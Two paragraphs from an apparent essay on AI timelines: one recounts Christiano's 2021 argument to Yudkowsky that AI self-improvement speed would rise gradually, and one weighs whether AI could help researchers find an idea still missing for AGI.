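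Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky was that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In the 2021 discussion he imagined measuring how long each new system would need to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level, and guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so a system that needed two years would appear much earlier than one that needed two hours. Forecasters could then extrapolate the new trend. Two years would still be short notice for anyone who had expected AGI to be several decades away.

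AI might help researchers find a missing idea sooner than past ideas were found, which weakens the argument against early dates. How much it weakens the argument depends on which idea is missing. If Cao is right that language models can't invent anything truly new, people will have to find the missing idea mostly by themselves, because the models lack the ability they would need to help. If the models lack something else, such as a way to keep learning after training, they might help researchers find it.
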